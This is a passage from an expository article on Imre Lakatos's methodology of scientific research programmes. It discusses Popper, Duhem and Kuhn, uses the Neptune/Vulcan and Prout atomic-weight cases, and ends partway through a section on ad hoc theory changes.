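# Research programmes as the unit of theory assessment: Lakatos and later work

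## Why single theories are hard to judge

In the philosophy of science, a research programme is a series of theories that share a set of central assumptions and a plan for developing them. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the term this meaning in the late 1960s. He argued that telling good science from bad requires looking at how such a series develops over time, because a verdict on one theory at one moment is unreliable. When a prediction fails, the theory may still be sound, since the cause may be, for example, a faulty instrument or a planet that nobody has yet seen. Lakatos developed his position while disputing Karl Popper's and Thomas Kuhn's accounts of how science deals with failed predictions.

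### Popper's criterion

Popper (1902–1994) wanted a way to separate science from doctrines that only resemble it. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) traced the question to Vienna in 1919, when he and his fellow students were discussing Einstein's theory of gravitation, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology". Admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler found confirmation wherever they looked. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler, who had not seen the child, explained the case at once and appealed to his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to think it was a defect in a theory to explain every case so easily. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Freud's theory could explain either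 man, he observed, and so could Adler's. A theory that fits whatever people might do gains no support from what they actually do.

Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, so during an eclipse the stars near the Sun's edge should appear slightly further from it than their positions in night-time photographs suggest. Arthur Eddington's expedition looked for this shift in 1919 and found it. Popper thought that if there had been no shift, the theory would simply have been wrong. He generalised from this difference that a theory is scientific if some possible observation would refute it, and that the more it rules out, the better. This property is usually called falsifiability. It rests on a logical asymmetry, since no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan disproves it.

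Popper knew that supporters can always protect a theory from contrary evidence by adding an ad hoc assumption, one that removes the conflict but predicts nothing new. He thought that a theory protected in this way loses its scientific standing, and that this had happened to Marxism. In his view, Marxism's early predictions were testable and failed, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

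The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises, disputed Popper's verdict on psychoanalysis. He objected that Popper had made up the case of the drowning child, and that Freud had said phobias in people whose sexual life was normal would refute his account of anxiety. This dispute is about whether Freud's theory meets Popper's standard, but physics, where Popper found his best examples, raises a more awkward problem for the standard itself.

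### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the problem in 1904–5, well before Popper wrote. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem first compared physics with physiology. A physiologist who believes that certain nerve roots carry the fibres for movement can cut one and see whether part of the body stops moving. A physicist cannot test a theory so directly, because every instrument reading relies on theories about how the instrument works, and the prediction under test relies on further theories. (Duhem added that a physiologist who uses a thermometer is in the same position, but takes the physicist's theories on trust.) An experiment in physics therefore tests a whole group of assumptions together.

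Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets the point out with Newton's theory as the example. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not, on their own, give the position of any planet on any night. To calculate one, an astronomer has to add auxiliary hypotheses: the masses of the Sun and planets, the number of planets, the assumption that no force except gravity matters. Let T stand for the central assumptions, A for all the auxiliaries together, and O for the observation that follows from them. The reasoning then runs:

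1. If T and A are both true, then O.
2. O is false.
3. Therefore T and A are not both true.

The inference, called modus tollens, is valid, but its conclusion is weak. If A contains n separate hypotheses, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ ways for T and the members of A to be true or false, and the failed prediction eliminates only the one in which all of them are true. With three auxiliaries, fifteen of the sixteen combinations remain possible, and T is true in seven of those.

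Duhem took his examples from optics. Newton's followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and from this they derived that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found by experiment that it travels more slowly. The astronomer François Arago thought this refuted the projectile theory for good. Duhem disagreed, because the derivation also needed assumptions about the forces that water exerts on the projectiles, and a physicist determined to keep the theory could have changed those instead. In another case, a physicist did identify a different assumption to change. Otto Wiener looked for a pattern of light and dark bands that should have appeared if F. E. Neumann was right about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. Henri Poincaré then showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis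 by giving up the assumption that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration.

The problem affects some scientific claims more than others. Gillies points out that Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, can be refuted fairly directly by recording many positions of a planet and finding that they do not lie on such an ellipse. But more general theories, such as Newton's, have no observable consequences without additional assumptions.

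Duhem thought a scientist should use "good sense", a trained judgement that logic cannot replace, to choose whether to change a theory or the assumptions around it. As Milena Ivanova notes, he denied that there could be a rule for this choice. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess the seat of an illness from its effects on the whole body because he cannot take the patient apart like a watch. After Foucault's result, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot stopped defending the projectile theory. Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown poor sense, although no logical rule forbade it. His account is probably a fair description of how physicists decide, but it is of little use for judging whether they have decided well.

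According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that scientists often blame an auxiliary hypothesis when a prediction fails. He saw nothing wrong with this as long as the replacement hypothesis leads to new predictions that could turn out false. His model case was the discovery of Neptune.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1820s Uranus, then the outermost known planet, was departing from its calculated orbit. Alexis Bouvard, who had computed the tables for it, faced Duhem's problem because he could not tell where the fault lay. In a remark that Mayer (2012) quotes, he left open whether the old observations were bad or some outside influence was acting on the planet, to be discovered later.

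Urbain Le Verrier took up the question in Paris in 1845. In the memoir he presented on 1 June 1846, he considered all the explanations then proposed and rejected all but one, an unseen body that was acting on Uranus continuously and altering its motion very slowly, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017). He calculated the body's position from the irregularities. John Couch Adams did the same independently in England. On 18 September Le Verrier sent Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory a letter that *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) discusses at length. Galle received it on 23 September and began searching that night. He called out the stars while his colleague Heinrich d'Arrest checked them against a chart. *Game of Orbits* (2018) reports that he found the new planet around midnight. Gillies puts it 52 arcminutes from the predicted position,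 less than two widths of the full Moon.

In terms of the schema, astronomers had kept T and changed one member of A. They replaced the assumption that no further planet was disturbing Uranus with the assumption that a planet with a particular mass and orbit was doing so. The new combination accounted for the old irregularities and predicted where observers could find the planet with a telescope.

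Mercury presented a similar puzzle. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, shifts gradually round the Sun, and the pull of the known planets accounts for most of the movement. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) reports that about 43 arcseconds per century are left over. That is less than an eightieth of a degree, but the measurements were good enough to show it. According to *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016), Le Verrier was unwilling to give up Newtonian gravity. In 1859 he repeated the approach that had worked before and proposed another planet, or at least a belt of smaller bodies, inside Mercury's orbit.

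For a while this looked like a second success. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, reported seeing a small dark object cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him that December and announced the discovery in January 1860. The planet became known as Vulcan. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) gives its supposed mass as about one seventeenth of Mercury's and its distance from the Sun as 0.14 of the Earth's. Professional and amateur observers searched for it for decades, and some believed they had seen it. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions Ledger's 1879 list of reported sightings of such bodies against the Sun between 1761 and 1865. None of the sightings was confirmed as a planet, and Vulcan does not exist. Mercury's motion was not explained until Einstein's general theory of relativity in 1915.

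The proposals of Neptune and Vulcan have the same form. In each, astronomers kept Newton's laws, replaced an auxiliary hypothesis about which bodies are present, and derived a new prediction they could check with a telescope. Both therefore meet Popper's condition for a legitimate rescue. Nobody in 1859 could have told the good proposal from the bad one by inspecting them, and the recent success with Neptune was, if anything, a reason to believe that Vulcan existed.

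Observers found Neptune but not Vulcan, yet this difference does not settle what to think of Newton's theory. The failed search counted against the combination of Newton's laws with Vulcan, which left astronomers with the same choice as before. Lakatos asked what would have happened if Galle had found nothing in 1846. He answered that astronomers would have kept Newton's theory and blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt that hid the planet. The case of Mercury comes close to testing his answer. Observers looked for Vulcan for more than fifty years and found nothing, and although a few astronomers tried small changes to Newton's law, the profession as a whole did not abandon it.

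Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, illustrates the pattern with an imaginary case. A physicist before Einstein uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet deviates from it. The physicist suggests that the gravity of a second, unknown planet is responsible, one so small that astronomers need a bigger telescope to see it. When the telescope is ready three years later, it shows nothing. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the second planet, but a satellite sent to look for the cloud does not find it. The physicist next suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but another satellite detects no field. A positive result at any stage would have been celebrated as a major success for Newtonian science. The negative results lead either to another auxiliary hypothesis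 or to the case being forgotten in old journals.

Lakatos concluded from this story that a theory such as Newton's, taken alone, may not forbid any observable state of affairs. The theory excludes a given event only if nothing else is interfering, which no observation can establish because it is a claim about the whole universe. On a strict reading of Popper's criterion, some of the most admired theories in physics would therefore be unscientific. A follower of Popper can answer that the physicist in the story did take risks and had three hypotheses refuted. But the evidence never obliges the physicist to give up Newton's theory, and nothing in the story shows when it has become foolish to continue.

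### Kuhn's reply and Lakatos's proposal

Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, thought that Popper had misdescribed scientists' everyday work. He argued this in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and again, directly to Popper, at a London colloquium in July 1965, in a paper printed in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave 1970). On Kuhn's account, most research is "normal science", in which researchers treat the current theory as the rules of a game and try to solve puzzles within it. If a solution fails, colleagues doubt the researcher's skill rather than the theory, so the attempt is a test of the researcher. Researchers may set aside an anomaly, an observation that conflicts with the current theory, for years. A crisis begins only when the best people in a field fail repeatedly. Researchers carry out the kind of tests Popper admired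 only during a crisis or when a rival theory is already at hand. A revolution may follow, in which the field replaces one theory with another.

Kuhn used astrology to show the difference. Popper had said that astrologers kept their forecasts too vague to fail. Kuhn replied that the historical record contains many forecasts that failed outright, and that astrologers admitted it. They had reasonable excuses, since few people knew the exact moment of their birth and the tables of planetary positions were poor. But an astronomer whose prediction failed could remeasure, recalculate or adjust the model, while an astrologer could learn nothing from a particular failure that would improve the craft. The cases of Uranus and Mercury fit this account rather well, since astronomers treated both misfits as puzzles to solve with Newton's laws.

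Kuhn held that logic and experiment cannot fully determine how scientists choose between theories once a crisis has begun. He thought the explanation of scientific progress must ultimately be "psychological or sociological", meaning that it must describe what scientists value and how their institutions pass those values on.

Lakatos accepted much of Kuhn's criticism of Popper but rejected Kuhn's account of how scientists change theories. He wrote that it turned the change into a "mystical conversion", a matter for the psychology of groups. He argued that if the only measure of a theory is the number, faith and vocal energy of its supporters, then truth lies in power, and he feared the consequences for the social sciences and politics. This charge is harsher than Kuhn's text warrants. Kuhn wrote that scientists may reject a theory for good reason, and he listed some of their criteria, including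 precision, simplicity and the number of puzzles solved. But he also said that these values often conflict and that scientists do not all apply them in the same way, and he did not offer what Lakatos wanted, a standard by which an outsider could say that a scientific community had chosen badly.

Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories rather than a single theory. Scientists may keep a hard core of central assumptions through many failed predictions and revise the auxiliary hypotheses around it, as the Newtonians did. The resulting series deserves praise when its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true.

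Lakatos (1922–1974) was born in Hungary, fled after Soviet tanks crushed the 1956 uprising, and taught in Popper's department at the London School of Economics from 1960, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). He wrote his main paper on research programmes in 1968–9, published it in 1970, and gave a short version as a radio lecture in 1973.

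## The parts of a research programme

Lakatos described a research programme as two sets of assumptions with two sets of instructions for handling them. The hard core is the set of central assumptions that workers in the programme decline to blame when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme it consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around it lies the protective belt, the changeable set of auxiliary hypotheses, which includes the masses and starting positions of the bodies and the theories of the instruments. The negative heuristic is the rule that failed predictions count against the belt and not against the core. The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for building better versions of the theory. (A heuristic is a guide to solving problems.)

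In the notation of Duhem's problem, T is the hard core and A is the protective belt. A failed prediction doesn't logically determine which of them to change, and the negative heuristic is a decision to keep T and change A. Lakatos wrote that the core is irrefutable "by the methodological decision of its proponents", but he thought they might have to give it up if the programme stopped predicting new facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the role of auxiliary hypotheses rather paradoxical. They connect the core to observation, which makes it possible for the theory to fail a test, but they are also what scientists blame when it fails.

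Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, used letters to show how this works in his story of the misbehaving planet. C is the core and B₁ is the initial belt. The belt becomes B₂ when the physicist adds an unseen planet, B₃ with the addition of a dust cloud, and B₄ with a revised theory of the satellite's instruments. Each combination of C with a belt is a complete theory that observation can refute, and the physicist accepts that three of them have failed but keeps C in all four.

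The negative heuristic specifies only what the physicist should leave alone. The idea of looking for another planet comes from the positive heuristic, because in a programme about bodies that attract each other, an unexplained deviation is a reason to look for another body. The physicist may also do nothing for now. Lakatos thought scientists with a good plan can list an anomaly and put it aside, hoping that a later version of the theory will explain it.

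### Newton's sequence of models

Lakatos made a stronger claim for the positive heuristic. He thought that it largely fixes the order of work in advance, whatever the known anomalies happen to be. His evidence is a reconstruction of how Newton developed the theory of the planets, in seven models:

1. One planet moves round a fixed Sun, and both are points without size. In this model Newton derived from Kepler's ellipse that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance.
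2. The Sun and the planet both move round their common centre of gravity. By Newton's third law, the planet pulls the Sun as hard as the Sun pulls the planet, so the Sun cannot stay still. If their masses are M and m and they are a distance d apart, the Sun's distance from the centre of gravity is dm/(M + m), which is small but not zero. This was a theoretical difficulty, and no observation had pointed to it.
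3. Several planets move round the Sun, which attracts them all, but they do not attract one another. Lakatos mentions no anomaly that led Newton to this model. It was false by Newton's own law, under which all bodies attract each other.
4. The Sun and planets become balls. A point that has mass would be infinitely dense, and a background theory that nobody had spelled out ruled this out. The difficulty was again theoretical. The mathematics was hard, and according to Lakatos it delayed Newton's *Principia* by more than a decade.
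5. The balls spin and wobble. Lakatos again mentions no anomaly.
6. The planets attract one another, so that each disturbs the others' orbits. Lakatos says that only at this point did Newton begin to look "more anxiously at the facts". The model accounted for many of them, at least qualitatively, and failed to account for many others.
7. The planets bulge instead of being perfectly round. This is the only change that Lakatos places after a comparison with the data, and so the only one that looks like an answer to anomalies.

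Newton must have known that the early models were false, and he could foresee roughly what would replace them. Lakatos thought this was the clearest sign that a positive heuristic exists. He defined a "model" as a set of initial conditions that scientists know they will have to replace as the programme develops. He summed up Newton's plan in the principle that the planets are "gravitating spinning-tops of roughly spherical shape". Anyone who starts from this principle can see that a model with point-like planets will have to be replaced by one with balls, and later by one in which the balls spin. The principle is more flexible than the hard core, since planets also have electrical and magnetic properties that may affect their motion. Scientists can revise such a plan when it stops producing results and still keep the core.

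Lakatos reports in a footnote that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, following the historian Florian Cajori, gave a different reason for Newton's delay. In Reichenbach's version, Newton found that his calculations disagreed with observation and put the manuscript in a drawer. He published some twenty years later, after a French expedition had corrected the figure for the Earth's circumference. If this is right, an anomaly did stop the work for a long time, but an anomaly can stop work without determining what scientists do next. The changes from a fixed Sun to a moving one and from points to balls make sense without any new data, so they show that a programme can advance several steps without anomalies to direct it, though not that most programmes do.

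### Prout's programme

Lakatos's other main example of a programme surrounded by anomalies is William Prout's, where the anomalies came from laboratory chemistry. In 1815 Prout, a physician with an interest in chemistry, anonymously published *On the Relation between the Specific Gravities of Bodies*. He calculated how heavy various elements would be as gases compared with hydrogen, and obtained whole numbers: 14 for nitrogen, 16 for oxygen and 36 for chlorine. The following year he suggested that hydrogen might be the "first matter" of the ancients, from which everything else is made.

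*Elements and Atoms*, Le Moyne College's annotated edition of the papers, follows the historian William Brock in separating two hypotheses. The first is that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. The second is that the atoms of all elements consist of hydrogen. In Lakatos's terms, the second is the natural candidate for the hard core. The first follows from it only with further assumptions, for example that the chemist has weighed a pure sample.

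Prout's figures depended on generous rounding. For chlorine, he started from the density of hydrogen chloride gas, which others had measured as 1.278 times that of air. He raised this to 1.2845 because he thought similar experiments on oxygen and nitrogen had come out slightly low. This gave chlorine a density of 2.5, which is 36 times his figure for hydrogen, 0.0694. According to Le Moyne College, the adjustment was unjustified, and an error of one per cent in Prout's work on potassium would allow any value from 39 to 41 times that of hydrogen. His measurements were good for their time but could neither support nor refute his hypothesis.

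In his main text, Lakatos says that when the programme began, Prout knew of many anomalies and blamed them on impure samples. In a footnote he corrects this, saying that Prout denied there were any anomalies and gave chlorine's atomic weight as exactly 36. Lakatos called his version a "rational reconstruction", a history arranged to show reasoning that is sound by the standards of his methodology. He thought historians should write such a reconstruction first and then compare it with what happened, and he said that his paper did not seriously attempt the comparison.

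Later measurements put chlorine at about 35.5, nearly midway between two whole numbers. In *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights*, Jean Stas recounts how opinion shifted. Edward Turner in 1833 and Frederick Penny in 1839 concluded that Prout was wrong, but then he and Jean-Baptiste Dumas obtained a value for carbon that fitted perfectly. Charles Marignac confirmed in the 1840s that chlorine did not fit, and proposed halving the unit. Dumas later allowed quarters as well. These changes made the hypothesis much easier to satisfy, because a weight can be up to 0.5 from the nearest whole number but at most 0.125 from the nearest quarter.

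Stas, a Belgian chemist, began his long run of atomic weight measurements with what he called "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle. In 1860 he rejected it, including Dumas's modifications, as "a pure illusion". His value for chlorine was 35.46, which did not match even the half-unit figure of 35.5. The discrepancies were too large to be random error. In all twelve of his series of measurements, the gap between his average and the value Prout's supporters expected was at least about twice the largest disagreement among his own repeated trials, and in two series it was about fourteen or fifteen times as large.

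Marignac replied the same year. He accepted that Stas's experiments were exact, and his own earlier figure for chlorine, 35.456, was close to Stas's. But he questioned the assumption behind the calculations that a compound always contains its elements in exactly the proportions of their atomic weights. If silver nitrate always held a tiny excess of one ingredient, even the most careful chemist would get the same wrong answer every time. Marignac had already found that sulphuric acid is stable only when it contains about one per cent too much water. He therefore wanted chemists to determine each atomic weight from several quite different compounds. He also thought the weights were too close to Prout's numbers to be a coincidence, and he speculated that primordial atoms might not weigh exactly as much in a group as they do separately.

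Lakatos uses this reply to show that some chemists were encouraged where Stas had lost patience. In his account, Prout's supporters set out to overthrow the accepted methods of purifying substances and defeated the theories behind those methods one after another, though he does not name the theories. Marignac does not fit this account very well, because he expected that repeating the same experiments with still purer materials would bring a chemist no closer to Prout's numbers. He mainly defended the idea of a common matter, and treated the whole numbers as an approximate law that some unknown cause disturbs.

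William Crookes came closer to the answer in 1886, when he suggested that an atomic weight might be an average (quoted in Aston, 1922, *Isotopes*). Most calcium atoms, he proposed, might weigh 40, a few 39 or 41, and fewer still 38 or 42. He tried to separate such atoms by repeatedly precipitating the mineral yttria, and obtained fractions that glowed with different spectra. But the fractions turned out to be mixtures of ordinary elements, each with its own definite weight, and chemists dropped the proposal.

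Crookes's method of sorting, like his opponents' work, depended on the assumption that chemical means can separate any two pure elements. Research on radioactivity undermined this. In 1906 Bertram Boltwood discovered ionium, a radioactive substance that he could not separate from thorium by any chemical process. In a 1913 report, reprinted in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, Frederick Soddy counted over forty radioactive substances that shared only ten places in the periodic table. He called substances that share a place isotopes. They have different atomic masses but behave alike in chemical reactions, and Soddy saw that this probably explained why atomic weights show no simple ratios. Separating isotopes would require physical methods that depend on mass.

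Francis Aston then built the mass spectrograph, an instrument that sorts charged atoms by mass. *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* reports that chlorine is a mixture of atoms of weight 35 and 37, with no trace of a line at 35.46. If x is the share of the heavier kind, then 35(1 − x) + 37x = 35.46, so x is 0.23. Stas had measured the average weight of a mixture very accurately. Soddy later compared such work to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

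Lakatos's conclusion that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme is too generous. As he admits, the decisive step was a by-product of a different programme, Ernest Rutherford's research on radioactivity, and Prout's supporters had not thought of trying physical methods such as powerful centrifuges. Prout was also only partly right. On the scale that makes other atomic weights nearly whole, hydrogen weighs slightly more than 1, and atomic nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons, the nuclei of hydrogen. A nucleus weighs slightly less than its particles would separately, which is close to what Marignac had imagined. A chemist in 1870 had good grounds for giving up on whole-number weights, although the chemists who kept looking for a common building block had the better approach.

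### Facts that depend on theories

Lakatos used the dispute over chlorine to argue that what looks like a clash between a theory and a fact is often a clash between two theories. "All pure elements have whole-number weights" and "chlorine weighs 35.5" contradict each other only if the chlorine was a pure element. Lakatos divided this assumption into two claims. The first is that the sample went through, say, seventeen purifying procedures, which a careful experimenter can vouch for. The second is the theory that those procedures leave pure chlorine. He called it an interpretative theory because chemists use it to turn what they did in the laboratory into a statement of fact. An explanatory theory, in this case Prout's, is meant to account for the facts.

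The two can exchange roles. A chemist who trusts Prout can take a fractional weight as proof that the sample was impure, and the result then refutes the theory of purification. Aston, writing almost fifty years before Lakatos's paper, described the chemists' choice in a similar way. John Dalton had postulated that all atoms of an element have the same weight. If both Dalton and Prout were right, every element would have a whole-number weight. Measurements showed that they could not both be right, and chemists kept Dalton's postulate. Aston judged their decision "as wise in principle as it was wrong in fact", because they could not weigh single atoms and could have done nothing with the idea that atoms of different weights behave identically.

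Lakatos used an imaginary test of a theory of gravity to argue that a failed prediction doesn't show which theory is wrong. Astronomers at the Jodrell Bank radio telescope measure the positions of bodies that orbit a distant radio star, and the positions disagree with the theory. The measurements rely on a theory of radio optics, so the error might equally be there. In Lakatos's summary, scientists propose "a maze of theories, and Nature may shout INCONSISTENT". He thought the same problem applied to Galileo's sightings of Jupiter's moons, since Galileo had hardly any theory of how his telescope worked.

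In 1694, Newton was working on the motion of the Moon and found that some observations by John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, contradicted his theory. He visited Flamsteed, explained how to reinterpret the observations, and taught him a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, which Flamsteed used to correct his data. By his own account, Newton made no observations himself.

If theorists can blame the interpretative theory behind an observation, they could reject any unwelcome result. As a safeguard, Lakatos proposed a kind of appeal, in which a theorist may ask the experimenter to state the interpretative theory and may then propose a better one. Lakatos thought scientists should try replacing the explanatory theory, the interpretative theory and perhaps both, and keep whichever combination most increases what they can successfully predict. He admitted that this only postpones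 the difficulty, because scientists must at some point accept an observation report to find out whether a new prediction has succeeded. He still held that experience settles scientific disputes, but on his account this takes longer than Popper had supposed, and scientists can reopen disputes that were settled.

### What belongs to one programme

In Lakatos's usage, a theory is the core together with one particular belt. When he compared Newton with Einstein, he specified Newton's theory as of 1916, meaning the laws of motion and gravitation plus the initial conditions astronomers accepted that year. Observation could refute that theory without ending the programme. By contrast, "All swans are white" is a theory with no programme behind it. According to Lakatos, Newton despised people like Robert Hooke, who found a first simple model and took it for a discovery but could not develop it further.

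A research programme resembles what Kuhn called a paradigm, the framework that a scientific community takes for granted during normal science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn thought that Lakatos had restated Kuhn's own view in other words. The two accounts are indeed hard to tell apart as descriptions of how scientists behave. The main difference is that a paradigm depends on what the members of a community accept, whereas a programme consists of assumptions and rules that one can assess even if nobody believes them. Lakatos also thought that several programmes usually compete, while Kuhn expected one paradigm to dominate a field outside periods of crisis. The history of atomic weights supports Lakatos on this point. Most chemists came to side with Dalton, but Crookes said in 1886 that quite a few eminent chemists still saw some truth in Prout's idea.

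Papers on the same subject can belong to different programmes. Stas and Marignac studied many of the same elements by similar methods and obtained almost identical atomic weights. Stas took the results to refute Prout's idea, while Marignac treated them as a problem to solve by questioning an auxiliary hypothesis.

A series of theories can predict more and more and still lack the unity of a programme. If a physicist adds a claim about the colour of swans to Newton's theory, the new theory predicts more than the old one, but nobody would call this progress in physics. Lakatos called this problem the "tacking paradox" and answered that added assumptions must be connected to the original theory by more than the word "and". The positive heuristic is meant to supply that connection. In what he called mature science, this plan lets scientists anticipate new auxiliary hypotheses as well as new facts,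 as Newton could anticipate that he would need to model the planets as spinning balls. Lakatos contrasted this with "patched up" sequences of trial and error, which he thought were common in the social psychology of his day. He gave no measure of how close the connection has to be, so two historians could reasonably disagree about where one programme ends and another begins.

### Metaphysical hard cores

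Scientists protect the core by a decision, so it need not be a statement that observation could refute. Popper called statements about the world that no observation could refute "metaphysical". Lakatos's example is the mechanism of René Descartes and his followers, the doctrine that the universe is a huge clockwork in which pushing is the only cause of motion. Failing to find the clockwork behind a natural process does not refute the doctrine, since the clockwork may be well hidden. Yet the doctrine could guide research by discouraging work on forces that act across empty space and encouraging physicists to look for auxiliary hypotheses that would reconcile it with facts that seemed to conflict with it, such as Kepler's elliptical orbits.

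Newton's law of gravitation contradicts Cartesian mechanism only if attraction at a distance is the ultimate explanation. A Cartesian could regard the law as shorthand for hidden pushes, and Newton himself and several eighteenth-century French physicists tried to work out what those pushes might be. Lakatos would have counted this as good empirical science if the proposed mechanisms had predicted something new. They did not, and he dismissed the Cartesians' efforts as a "merely linguistic" reduction of Newton's theory to their own terms.

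The logical difference between the two cores matters less than one might expect. Newtonians also treated their laws as irrefutable, so scientists in both programmes tested the belt rather than the core. The logical form of a core is also partly a choice, since "All natural processes are clockworks" would be refutable if scientists accepted a way to establish that some process is not a clockwork.

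Prout's programme had a similar core. Marignac noted in 1860, crediting Dumas, that the idea of a single primordial matter does not depend on the size of the unit, which might be a hundredth or a thousandth of a hydrogen atom. If the size is left open, no measurement of weights can refute the idea. It became testable when Prout chose hydrogen as the unit, and less testable each time his successors made the unit smaller.

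Popper also wrote of "metaphysical research programmes", and Nicholas Maxwell (2005), in *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism*, explains how his view differed from Lakatos's. Popper thought such programmes indispensable to science but did not count their central ideas as scientific knowledge, whereas Lakatos judged them by the same standard as any other programme. Maxwell objects that a core can then be assessed only by the empirical success of the theories built on it, which may take decades to become clear. He proposes arranging the assumptions of physics in levels, from specific ones, such as that everything consists of particles that interact by contact, to very general ones, such as that a single kind of explanation covers all phenomena. Physicists could then criticise a specific assumption for conflicting with a more general one, without waiting to see whether the programme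 succeeds. This might let them judge a core sooner, but only if they already accept the general assumptions, which Maxwell grants are conjectures with no justification of their own.

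## Progressive and degenerating change

Scientists who want to keep a hard core can usually remove an anomaly by changing the protective belt. The new version's agreement with known observations means little, because they designed it to agree. Lakatos called the step from one theory in a series to the next a problemshift, and judged it by what the new theory predicts that the old one did not.

### The definitions

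Lakatos assessed series of theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, in which scientists make each theory from the one before by adding auxiliary hypotheses or reinterpreting terms to deal with an anomaly. He required each theory to keep the unrefuted content of its predecessor, within the limits of observational error. A series is theoretically progressive if each new theory also has excess content, meaning that it predicts some new and unexpected fact. It is empirically progressive if observation confirms some of this excess content. Lakatos called a series progressive if it is both theoretically and empirically progressive, and degenerating otherwise.

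The new fact must be one that earlier knowledge made improbable or ruled out. Lakatos did not count the move from "swan A is white" to "all swans are white" as progress, even though it leads one to expect that swan B is white as well. His model case is the step from Newton's theory, as it stood in 1916, to Einstein's. Einstein's theory reproduced Newton's successes and explained the motion of Mercury, and its excess content included the bending of starlight, which the 1919 eclipse observations confirmed.

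Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, a paper about modified theories of gravity, restate the requirements as four conditions, which they take from Martin Carrier. For the step from any theory Tᵢ to the next, Tᵢ₊₁:

- **C1.** The step conforms to the programme's positive and negative heuristic.
- **C2.** Tᵢ₊₁ reproduces the empirical successes of Tᵢ.
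- **C3.** Tᵢ₊₁ predicts some novel, unexpected fact.
- **C4.** Observation confirms at least part of this new content.

On their reading, a programme is theoretically progressive if every step meets C1 to C3, and empirically progressive if every step also meets C4. Lakatos's first definitions concern only content and omit C1, but he needed it later to deal with additions unrelated to the rest of the theory.

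C4 is stricter than the standard Lakatos finally settled on. His first definition, for series of theories in general, requires every new theory to lead to an actual discovery. For research programmes, he required new content at every step but confirmation only "intermittently". The difference makes sense because a theorist can work out whether a proposed change predicts anything new, but confirming the prediction may take better instruments, luck or time. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. If scientists had to give up a programme at the first step without a confirmed prediction, they would lose many good ones.

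Lakatos's story of the misbehaving planet shows how much depends on this allowance. Every step in it has new content, but the searches find nothing, so by the strict definition the series is degenerating. Later in the same paper, Lakatos nevertheless cited it as an example of progress, on the ground that each prediction "is in the end verified". No prediction is verified in the story as he first told it, so that series is only theoretically progressive, and the word "intermittently" does not specify how many failures in a row are allowed.

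Lakatos also changed the meaning of falsification. In his usage, a theory is falsified only when someone has proposed another that explains the first theory's successes, makes additional predictions, and has had some of those predictions confirmed. An experiment alone therefore cannot falsify a theory. A refutation without an alternative, he wrote, shows only "the poverty of our imagination" in finding a way to save the theory. An anomaly becomes evidence against the old theory when a better theory explains it. On this view, Mercury's unexplained motion became evidence against Newton's theory only in 1915, when general relativity explained it.

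This sounds odd if "falsified" means "shown to be false". Newton knew that his model with a fixed Sun was false before he had the next one. Lakatos was describing when scientists should replace a theory, and he suggested in a footnote that "superseded" might be a better word. That word makes the claim easier to accept but less surprising, since a theory can be superseded only by another theory.

### Three ways of being ad hoc

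Scientists often complain that a change is ad hoc, and Lakatos distinguished three faults that they might have in mind.

The simplest failing is that the change adds no new content. Lakatos's example is Galileo's doctrine that objects on Earth naturally move in circles. It helped to reconcile a moving Earth with everyday experience, but according to Lakatos it ruled out nothing that Aristotle's physics and Copernicus's astronomy had not already ruled out. Lakatos's friend, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, had suggested the case to him as an ad hoc theory that was still valuable. Lakatos replied that it was worthless as a guide to research, although he conceded elsewhere that such devices do no harm if scientists treat them as problems and not as solutions. The proposal to halve Prout's unit of atomic weight was worse by this standard, because it reduced the theory's content.

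A change can also add new content that turns out to be entirely wrong. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed a theory of radiation in which energy is conserved only on average over many atomic processes. The claim was bold and testable, and experiments contradicted all of its new predictions, so the proposal satisfied C3 but failed C4. The example, which Popper had used earlier, shows that a theory can be ad hoc in Lakatos's sense without being evasive.

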